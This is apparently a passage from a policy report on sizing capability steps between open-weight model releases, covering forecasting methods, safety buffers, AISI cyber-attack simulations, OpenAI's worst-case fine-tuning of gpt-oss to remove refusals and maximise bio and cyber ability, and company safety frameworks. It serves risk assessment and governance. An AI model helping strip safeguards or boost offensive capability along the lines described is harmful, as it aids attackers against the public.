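A developer can look for early signs of a jump instead of relying on the trend alone, for example by replacing pass-or-fail results with continuous scores. In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI records how many steps a model completes on average. If one model reaches step 10 and its successor reaches step 20, the developer has a warning before any model finishes the attack.

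Such scores can mislead if the last few steps need an ability that the earlier ones do not. Multiple-choice tests have a subtler problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained* (2024) traces it to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still choose a wrong one if its confidence in that one has grown even more. Bhagia and colleagues tried a score that accounted for wrong answers, but it made their forecasts worse on several tests, so a developer may need a different score for each task.

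A developer can also fine-tune its current model on the dangerous task. If a small amount of training produces the ability, the current model probably already had most of what it needed, and a somewhat stronger model may show the ability without special training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training drew out hidden abilities, so that models with similar training compute differed widely in capability.

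A negative result is harder to interpret. The smaller model may lack knowledge that the larger one will have, or the developer may have no good examples of a new kind of attack. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for bad behaviour can fail because it looks in the wrong place or stops short of the best solution. A search can also find behaviour too rare to matter in ordinary use, but that rarity is less reassuring when an attacker has the weights and can run the same search.

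Repeated attempts can reveal an ability while it is still rare. As with the zero-incident bound, if all 100 of 100 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. If all 10,000 of 10,000 fail, that limit falls to about 0.03%. With that many attempts, a developer could notice a success rate rising from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, which a handful of trials would probably miss.

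Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare failures from a limited number of trials. For each of many prompts, they measured the probability *p* that the model would produce a particular harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted this to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

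This is useful because the public will make far more attempts than any evaluator can. But the method only extends the results to more prompts for the same model, up to about 1,000 times as many, not to a stronger model. It also relies on later prompts resembling those in the test, whereas attackers learn from their failures and change what they ask. And repeated attempts are hard to collect when each one takes hours or needs an expert to judge the result.

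Once training has begun, the developer can test *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. For a fourfold step, it can test after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the planned training. If capability rises sharply at the halfway point, the developer has time to stop or prepare stronger safeguards. Checkpoints also help show how far to trust a forecast. In Bhagia and colleagues' experiments, tests whose loss fluctuated more over a small model's last ten checkpoints tended to have larger forecasting errors for the 7-billion-parameter target model, with a correlation of 0.82.

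An unfinished model can look weaker than the progress of its training would suggest. Developers usually make progressively smaller updates to the weights towards the end of training, which improves the model. A checkpoint from halfway through lacks that improvement, and it has usually had none of the post-training that may produce a large part of the gain. The developer therefore has to keep testing until it has chosen the version it will publish. AISI had already reported on one version of Mythos Preview when it received a newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. The new checkpoint solved one of these, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model that AISI tested had solved it.

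## Setting a buffer for improvements after release

A developer that tests the exact version it will publish learns what the model can do on the day of release, but people who download the weights can keep improving it for years. They can fine-tune it, connect it to new tools, let it work longer on each task, or train it on the output of stronger models built after the developer's tests. The safety buffer has to cover these gains as well as errors in the tests.

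New techniques improve hosted models too, but the developer of a hosted model can restrict or withdraw it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggest that a developer may need less buffer if it monitors how people use its model and can restrict risky features. If it retests a hosted model every six months with the latest methods, its buffer has to cover only about six months of improvement. The developer of an open-weight model can also retest it but cannot withdraw it if the result is bad, so the buffer has to cover improvements for as long as people find the model worth using.

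### Why a test can read too low

A test can underestimate what users will eventually get from a model for four reasons:

- Weak elicitation: the model already has the ability, but the testers fail to draw it out with methods available today.
- Later post-training: someone trains the model further or builds better tools around it after release.
- Inference compute: users let the model work longer, or try more often, than the testers did.
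- Measurement noise: the model happens to do worse on the test than it would on average.

Better testing can remove much of the error from weak elicitation and small compute budgets. Using more tasks also reduces noise, which can be large. If a model's true success rate is 50% and testers give it one attempt at each of 71 tasks, the 95% margin is about plus or minus 12 percentage points. But testing can't measure the effect of techniques that haven't been invented yet.

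### Expressing later gains in steps

A developer can compare a later improvement with a planned step only if it measures both in the same unit. Davidson and colleagues proposed the *compute-equivalent gain*, which applies the idea of effective compute to a single technique. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute *C* and then adds the technique. The gain is *C′*/*C*, where *C′* is the estimated compute that the same kind of model would have needed to perform as well without the technique.

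A gain of 4 equals one fourfold step, and a gain of *g* equals ln *g* / ln 4 fourfold steps. The table shows this conversion for three of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference cost | Fourfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged | 1.7 |
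| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged | over 2.2 |
| Having a second model choose among 100 solutions to a maths problem | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times | over 2.3 |

Most of the surveyed techniques had gains above 5 and some were above 20, so a single technique was often worth between one and two fourfold steps. Training on a larger model's explanations is especially relevant to open weights, because it lets an old model benefit from newer ones. This requires a better model to learn from, but one will usually exist if the old model stays in circulation for years.

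These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from papers by researchers who had reason to choose flattering tests. The gains also varied greatly by subject. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text was equivalent to about a fivefold increase in compute on some science and maths tests and a more than 67-fold increase on harder maths. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to the hard maths results and added a simple voting method, the estimate rose to 1.2 million-fold, and they considered some of their fitted figures implausibly high. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models before release. Adding a 5- to 20-fold allowance to the tested ability of a 2026 model would therefore count some of the same gains twice.

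Large gains from post-training are still possible, as DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed. The original developers made both improvements, using data and expertise that few outsiders have. But outsiders can make some improvements with few resources. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports improving an open-weight model's success on a set of security puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting level. The work used the equivalent of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and no help from a stronger model. The puzzles came from a competition for high-school students, so the result is better evidence of how few resources improvement can require than of how dangerous the improved model was.

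To convert a gain like this into steps, a developer needs to know how much its own past steps raised the same score. Suppose fine-tuning raises success from 50% to 70%, a rise of 0.85 in log-odds. If each earlier step was a fourfold increase in effective compute and raised the log-odds by 0.6, the fine-tuning was equivalent to 0.85/0.6, or about 1.4, steps, which is about a sevenfold increase in effective compute. The same fine-tuning might not raise the score on another test.

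### Inference compute in cyber tests

The best recent measurements concern inference compute. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the highest budget, an average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A developer that stops its tests at 2.5 million tokens therefore misses abilities that almost any attacker could afford to use.

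AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect in time horizons. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress by the leading models at the 4.7 months per doubling that AISI had estimated with the smaller budget. If the industry's effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year, the larger budget had about the same effect as a 20- to 40-fold increase in effective compute, or between two and three fourfold steps.

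This conversion depends heavily on the trend used. AISI found that progress over the past year was about 60% faster when it tested models with the larger budget. If a doubling takes only 2.9 months, the same sevenfold gain equals about eight months of progress and a 6- to 10-fold increase in effective compute. The developer should use the trend that matches the budget in its own tests.

Progress looked faster at the larger budget because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. An allowance based on the last model is therefore likely too small for the next one, so the developer should measure it again at each stage.

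It is unclear where the gains stop. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models in simulated network attacks, found no plateau. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models tested on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. In "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, three of five models were still improving near 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off, though at a high average number of completed steps.

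Larger token budgets have different effects in other subjects. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times the usual one also added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

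Even in cybersecurity, some models gain little from extra tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one whose success rate on Cybench hardly rose as its token budget grew, even though it ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed, which suggested that the budget was too small. The researchers simulated smaller budgets by cutting completed runs short, so they could not show what a budget above their original limit would have added.

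The allowance also depends on how freely an attacker can retry. Wei and colleagues point out that someone analysing a program on their own computer can start again after every failure, whereas a live system may lock them out. A success rate over hundreds of attempts is therefore realistic for finding flaws in downloaded software, but much less so for breaking into a guarded network.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

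A developer can replace some of these allowances with a measurement by doing what a capable attacker would do to the model. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They made one version that no longer refused harmful requests. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using the company's best reinforcement learning methods. The biology version practised with a web browser, and the cybersecurity version practised on *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which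 the solver breaks into a system or file to find hidden text.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields, so it served as a reference point below that threshold.

In biology, the training helped considerably. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. On four tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

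In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other ways of improving performance, including extra inference compute, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which cyber training did not fix.

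OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them, and says these findings contributed to its decision to release the model. Its comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI had not given those models the same harmful training and so probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

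The test gives a good estimate of what a well-funded attacker could have achieved with the methods of August 2025, though the estimate may be low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete, that their tools were fairly simple, and that more training on biological texts might have helped.

OpenAI's result for extra compute does not account for methods developed later. In March 2026, seven months after the gpt-oss release, AISI published its finding that models released from November 2025 onward could make good use of much larger token budgets. AISI also found that this ability varies by model, so gpt-oss may not have it. But if somebody finds a cheap way to train it into older models, OpenAI's result will no longer hold.

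METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It also notes that the method's imagined attacker does not cover some routes to a more dangerous model. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the new weights, which others could then adapt further. A buffer for open weights has to allow for improvements that build on one another.

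### Adding up the buffer

Gains in effective compute multiply, so they add when measured in steps. Suppose one developer tests its model quickly, with a simple set-up and a small token budget, and another fine-tunes the same model and tests it with a large one. The allowances below are invented.

| Source of underestimation | Quick test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 2 times | already measured |
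| Inference compute | 4 times | already measured |
| Later post-training | 5 times | 5 times |
| Measurement noise | 2 times | 2 times |
| Total buffer | 80 times, or 3.2 fourfold steps | 10 times, or 1.7 fourfold steps |

The thorough test measures the factor of eight that the quick tester assumes, but it doesn't make the model any safer. If the quick tester's guesses were right, the thorough tester will find the model eight times closer to the threshold, and both will reach the same decision. But the assumed factor could be wrong by a large amount in either direction.

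Multiplying all the allowances together can also make the buffer too large. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when people apply several techniques to the same task, so two fivefold gains will probably combine to less than a 25-fold gain. Some techniques overlap with the allowance for inference compute. For example, choosing among 100 solutions uses far more compute per task, so a developer that includes the technique's full gain would count that compute twice by adding a separate allowance for the 100 attempts.

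Measurement noise has to be treated differently because it can push a score up as well as down. If two errors are independent, the developer can square their margins, add the squares and take the square root. Margins of 3 and 4 points combine to 5 points instead of 7. The prediction interval for a model that does not exist yet already includes the noise in past test scores, so the developer should not add it again. After training and testing the model, the developer can drop the forecasting error and keep only the noise in the new test.

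The threshold may already include a buffer. If a developer has set a lower threshold for open-weight models because users will improve them, subtracting an allowance for the same improvements counts them twice. The developer would do better to define the threshold as the level at which harm becomes unacceptable and list every allowance separately.

### How the buffer grows with time

The longer people use a model, the more techniques they will have to improve it. If new methods raise the capability of existing weights by a factor of *h* each year, the allowance for later post-training over *T* years is *h*^*T*. If *h* is 2, a hosted model that the developer retests every six months needs a 1.4-fold allowance. An open-weight model that people use for three years needs an eightfold allowance, which equals one and a half fourfold steps. At that rate, the fivefold allowance in the table would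 last about 2.3 years.

Davidson and colleagues left measuring this rate to future research. A developer that stages its releases is well placed to estimate it, because its earlier models are already public. Each year it can apply the best available methods, including those published by outsiders, to the model from the last stage and compare the result with the original worst-case test. Testing one model gives only a rough estimate, and Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefit more from new techniques. Still, the rate is one of the few things a developer can learn from an earlier release without detecting misuse.

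Falling prices also increase the allowance for inference compute. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens. If the price of a token halves every year, an attacker who can afford 50 million tokens today could afford 200 million in two years. At that rate of gain, the success rate would rise to about 41% without any change to the model.

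The buffer usually needs to cover improvements only until a much stronger open-weight model is available, because attackers then have little reason to spend months improving the old one. GLM-5.2 came out ten months after gpt-oss-120b and scored 11 points higher on Epoch's index, a larger gain than most outsiders could expect from fine-tuning. An old model may remain attractive if it is small enough to run on cheap hardware or if people have built tools around it. If developers agree to release models more slowly, each one will remain the best available for longer and will need a larger buffer.

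### Filtering the training data

A developer can also reduce how much attackers can gain by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A model that never learned much virology gives an attacker less to build on than one that learned to refuse questions about it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was over ten times more effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. Casper and colleagues report that one filtering method took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

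The results depend on how much data the developer removes and in which field. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing the dangerous parts, so this result is consistent with the institute's, but it shows that a developer cannot claim a smaller buffer just because it filtered some of its data.

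Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics within them. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking skills, which overlap heavily with the skills that defenders and ordinary programmers need. An attacker may also be able to restore missing knowledge through further training, or let the model look it up. Much of the biology gain in OpenAI's test came from browsing the web.

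To find out how much smaller the buffer can be, a developer could train two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and run the same worst-case test on both. Suppose harmful fine-tuning produces a fivefold gain in biology without the filter and a twofold gain with it. The buffer for biology then shrinks by a factor of 2.5, which is about two-thirds of a fourfold step on a log scale. The buffer for cyber attacks stays the same, so if the model is closer to its cyber threshold than to its biology threshold, the filter will not allow a larger step.

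### Whether outsiders can check a buffer

Published safety frameworks rarely give outsiders enough information to repeat this kind of calculation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Outsiders can't work out how large a margin a company has kept, or why, if the company hasn't defined its limit.

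The gpt-oss release had this problem despite its unusually detailed tests. When METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss came close to o3 on several biology tests. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI placed the model below the threshold, but not how many years of improvements the remaining distance would cover.

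## Step sizes in company policies and the EU code of practice

Outsiders can seldom tell how large a margin a company keeps, but in 2023 and 2024 three companies published numbers for something close to a step size. Each number was the factor by which a model's effective compute could grow before the company tested it again for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic chose four, OpenAI two and Google DeepMind six. These numbers are a weak basis for limiting an open-weights developer's steps, because the companies wrote the rules for testing models whose weights they kept private, and none published a calculation to support its choice. All three have since moved towards rules that rely more on judgement.

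### Anthropic's fourfold interval

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) assigned models to AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict requirements for security and deployment. It placed Claude 2, the company's model at the time, at level 2. Anthropic promised to test for signs of level 3 after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model between large training runs.

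The interval was meant to limit overshoot. Anthropic trains models in discrete sizes, and a serious evaluation takes time, so a model could pass a dangerous level before anyone checked. The company therefore designed its tests to trigger below that level. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, larger than the interval, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

Suppose the tests trigger at 100 units of effective compute and the dangerous level is at 600. In the worst case, a model is at 99 units when Anthropic tests it, and nothing triggers. The next test, at 396 units, triggers, which leaves a factor of 600/396, or about 1.5, before the dangerous level. If the training run uses compute at a steady rate, it will go from 396 to 600 in about half the time it took to reach 396. Anthropic has to finish testing within that time, and any error in the tests also has to fit within the factor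 of 1.5.

If a test was triggered and Anthropic already had the security measures for the next level, it would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was in fact close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

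The policy also said that if a model already in use proved more capable than the tests had suggested, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary. A developer that has published the weights cannot take any of these steps.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's intervals

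OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company committed to running its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It relied on a scale of risk from "low" to "critical" rather than adding a numerical buffer to this interval. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's explanation that monitoring gradations of risk would help the company get ahead of escalating threats.

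In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set the longest of the three intervals. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its "early warning" tests were meant to trigger before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of one of the company's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. A forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, describes this as a safety buffer of at least 6x.

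When the buffer equals the interval, the worst case leaves almost no margin for error. If a test triggers at 100 units and the critical level is at 600, a model that was at 99 units at one test will be at 594 by the next. Any more margin has to come from setting the trigger lower. Google DeepMind wrote that it would choose tests it was "confident" would trigger in time, but did not say how confident it had to be.

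Google DeepMind also estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the common practice of increasing model size and training data in the same proportion, since training compute grows with their product and the square root of six is about 2.4. The step therefore looks much smaller when measured only by parameter count.

At the industry's recent pace, a fourfold step takes about five to six months and a sixfold step about six to eight. At that pace, the three-month rule would normally have required a test before either compute rule did. The compute rules mattered most for unusually large or fast training runs.

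### Where the numbers came from

Anthropic explained why its buffer should be larger than its interval. That reasoning counts against Google DeepMind's later choice of a sixfold interval with a sixfold buffer, but it would support a threefold or fivefold interval just as well as a fourfold one.

A commenter in an online discussion asked Anthropic's staff why the company had picked 4x. The commenter accepted that good evaluations take a lot of work, but worried about what could go undetected within a fourfold interval once models became very large. For example, a model in training could reach three times GPT-4's training compute before its next test. The question appears to have no public answer. The three-month rule partly addresses the worry by requiring a test during a slow training run, but a fast run could cover most of a fourfold step in under three months.

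Anthropic treated the number as provisional. It suggested that higher safety levels might call for testing at every twofold increase in effective compute, or a larger buffer. The cost of testing probably influenced the original choice, although the company did not say so.

A proper derivation of the step size would start from how much a dangerous ability can rise over the interval and the likely error in forecasting that rise. The forecasting research doesn't support a factor of four over other values, because the distance over which forecasts hold varies so much between abilities.

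### Why these intervals do not limit a weight release

The intervals limit how far models can advance between tests, but a staged weight release needs a limit on how far they can advance between publications. Suppose a company has published one model and is training a much larger one. It tests the new model at 4, 16 and 64 times the effective compute of the published one, finds nothing alarming, and releases the final version. The company has kept to a fourfold interval between tests, but the public has received a 64-fold step. The company may have learned very little about the second model from watching people use the first.

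The buffers also cover a different problem. Anthropic's factor of six allowed for growth during training and for the time its tests took, and the company could retest its models every three months. A developer that tests the exact weights it will publish doesn't have to allow for further training before release, but it does have to allow for years of improvement by other people, which could easily reach a factor of six.

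Anthropic's 2023 policy required experts to try to misuse any level 3 model in every form the company offered, including downloadable weights. It warned that a model might be unable to pass this test if its weights were public, because users could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the warning. For a level 3 model, the main obstacle to publishing the weights would have been the loss of safeguards, however small the capability step from the previous model.

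### How the companies revised their numbers

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the factor of four but changed what it triggered. The company would make a quick preliminary assessment of each model, and a comprehensive one only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed comprehensively. A model qualified if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, as measured by automated tests in risky fields, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no better measure.

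This version handled small steps that accumulate well. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so three successive improvements of 1.6 times would compound to a factor of 4.1 and trigger a new assessment. If it had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, none of the three would have triggered one.

Anthropic also allowed for a shorter step near a threshold. If an assessment found a model barely below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. A developer of open weights could similarly shorten its steps as it approaches a threshold, because a step size that was reasonable earlier may become reckless.

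Anthropic changed the interval from three months to six because the shorter schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over improving their methods, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company had also finished one round of tests three days late. The old rule implied a deadline for finishing the tests, whereas the new one mainly determined when a comprehensive assessment became necessary. Anthropic said it should ideally finish the assessment within about a month of that point.

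In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how much further training and better elicitation would improve a model's results. The buffer was the most explicit that any of the three companies had published, and Anthropic dropped it within 13 months. According to the changelog, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how much buffer the company should require.

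OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 replaced the twofold rule with a list of deployments that need an assessment. These include new frontier models that OpenAI plans to deploy externally and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Publishing the weights of an existing model can also require a new assessment if the earlier one no longer applies. This change is useful for open weights because a release can add risk even when the model's capabilities stay the same.

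Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the company first deploys a new frontier model externally. A later version needs another full assessment if its capabilities have increased materially and the increase could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To judge this, the company looks at the model's origin, size and benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of its early warning tests.

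Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The version that took effect in July 2026 also requires Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, serious misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and the automation of research. If Anthropic finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

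| Policy | When the company must test or report | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute and every three months | 6x |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major breakthrough | No multiple |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6x and every three months of fine-tuning | At least 6x or three months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | After 4x or six months of post-training gains | Informal estimate |
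| OpenAI, 2025 | Before certain kinds of deployment | No multiple |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and after material changes | Adjustable alert thresholds |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every three to six months, and for a "significantly more capable" model | No multiple |

### Judgement or a fixed multiple

The case for judgement is strongest where compute is a poor measure of danger. A rule based only on the main training run would have missed GLM-5.3's gain in exploiting software flaws. A company using judgement can respond to such a gain directly. It can also skip a full assessment of a larger model that is no better at anything dangerous and spend the time on better tests.

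Rigid rules can also discourage honesty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, examines the February 2026 rewrite, which introduced the Risk Reports and dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The paper reports Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund came to prefer an honest account of the company's constraints to promises it would not keep. A fixed interval might create a milder form of this incentive if a company could avoid an expensive test by measuring a step as 3.9x instead of 4x.

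But "significantly more capable" leaves even more room for this, because Anthropic decides what counts as significant and its policy does not attach a number to the word. An outsider who knew that effective compute had grown fivefold could have said that the 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment, but could not say whether the 2026 policy requires a separate analysis. Williams and Freund criticize the new system as a whole on related grounds, saying that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. An independent review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

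Another weakness of a schedule based on time is that the step between reports grows when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, but would grow 81-fold if the rate of progress doubled. Over six months, it would grow ninefold instead of threefold. The requirement for a separate analysis should catch some of these larger steps, but only those the company judges significant.

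Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to respond to this problem by testing more often, or by changing the level at which its tests raise an alert, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. The principle is sound, but the response is optional, and the framework doesn't specify what rate of progress would justify it. The company can also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable.

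A fixed multiple is more useful as a maximum than as the only trigger. A company could promise a full assessment after every fourfold step at the latest, and sooner if any test in a dangerous field showed an unexpected gain. The company could then use its judgement to shorten the interval but not to lengthen it. If it published its measurements, outsiders could check that it kept to the maximum, and it could still respond to a model like GLM-5.3.

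### The EU code of practice

The European Union included some of these ideas in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Commission and the member states endorsed it as adequate for this purpose in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce those duties from August 2026. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed the code. Meta, then a leading publisher of open weights, declined.

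The code requires companies to define *trigger points* for lighter tests throughout a model's life and to justify them, a step missing from the early company policies. A company can base these points on time, training compute, stage of development, the number and kind of users, inference compute or the tools available to the model. It must carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. The code does not prescribe a multiple, so a company could choose 2x, 4x or something else.

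Companies must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible improvements to the model after the assessment, weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past and the chance that users will get round the safeguards. A developer of open weights needs to allow for much the same things. The requirement to consider past accuracy is especially relevant to staging, because a developer that has forecast several of its own releases can use its past errors to set the margin for the next. But the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and leaves its size to the company.

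Under the EU code of practice, a company must update its risk assessment if something, such as further post-training or a serious incident, materially undermines its reasons for considering the model acceptable. For its most capable models on the market, it must also generally send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework uses very similar language to the first requirement.

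The code also has a rule for carrying evidence from one model to another. A company can take advantage of some exemptions, including from certain outside evaluations, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must be a model whose risks the company has no good reason to think unacceptable, normally because it has already passed a full assessment. The company also needs to know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards to make the comparison. It then has to meet three main conditions:

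- it does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- it knows of no other difference between the models that could be expected to increase the risk.

These conditions suit a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model, but they offer very little help to a developer whose next model is supposed to be better. In effect, the code allows evidence to carry over only when the step in dangerous capability is close to zero.

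Even a finding of no capability step needs a large test to be reliable. If two models each succeed on about half of 71 tasks, and the results are independent, the 95% margin on the difference in their success rates is about 16 percentage points, so a substantially stronger model could easily appear equal to the reference model. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,100 tasks, although running both models on the same tasks can reduce that number.

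The comparison is even harder when the weights will be public. If the reference model is available only through a monitored service, publishing a model with equal scores means releasing it without the controls that helped make the reference model safe. The developer would have to compare both models without safeguards and show that public access adds no material risk. If the next stage is a stronger model, the developer will generally need to assess that model in full, using the previous stage's record as supporting evidence.

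## Calculating the largest step and revising it after each stage

The company policies and the EU code leave the size of a step to judgement. A developer can instead calculate the largest step its evidence supports, using its earlier models' scores, a threshold and a buffer.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has released four open-weight models, each with four times the effective compute of the last. The models scored 20, 28, 31 and 41 out of 100 on a test of one dangerous ability. The developer has set its threshold at 70 and keeps a 10-point buffer for improvements users may make after release, so it will not publish a model that scores above 60.

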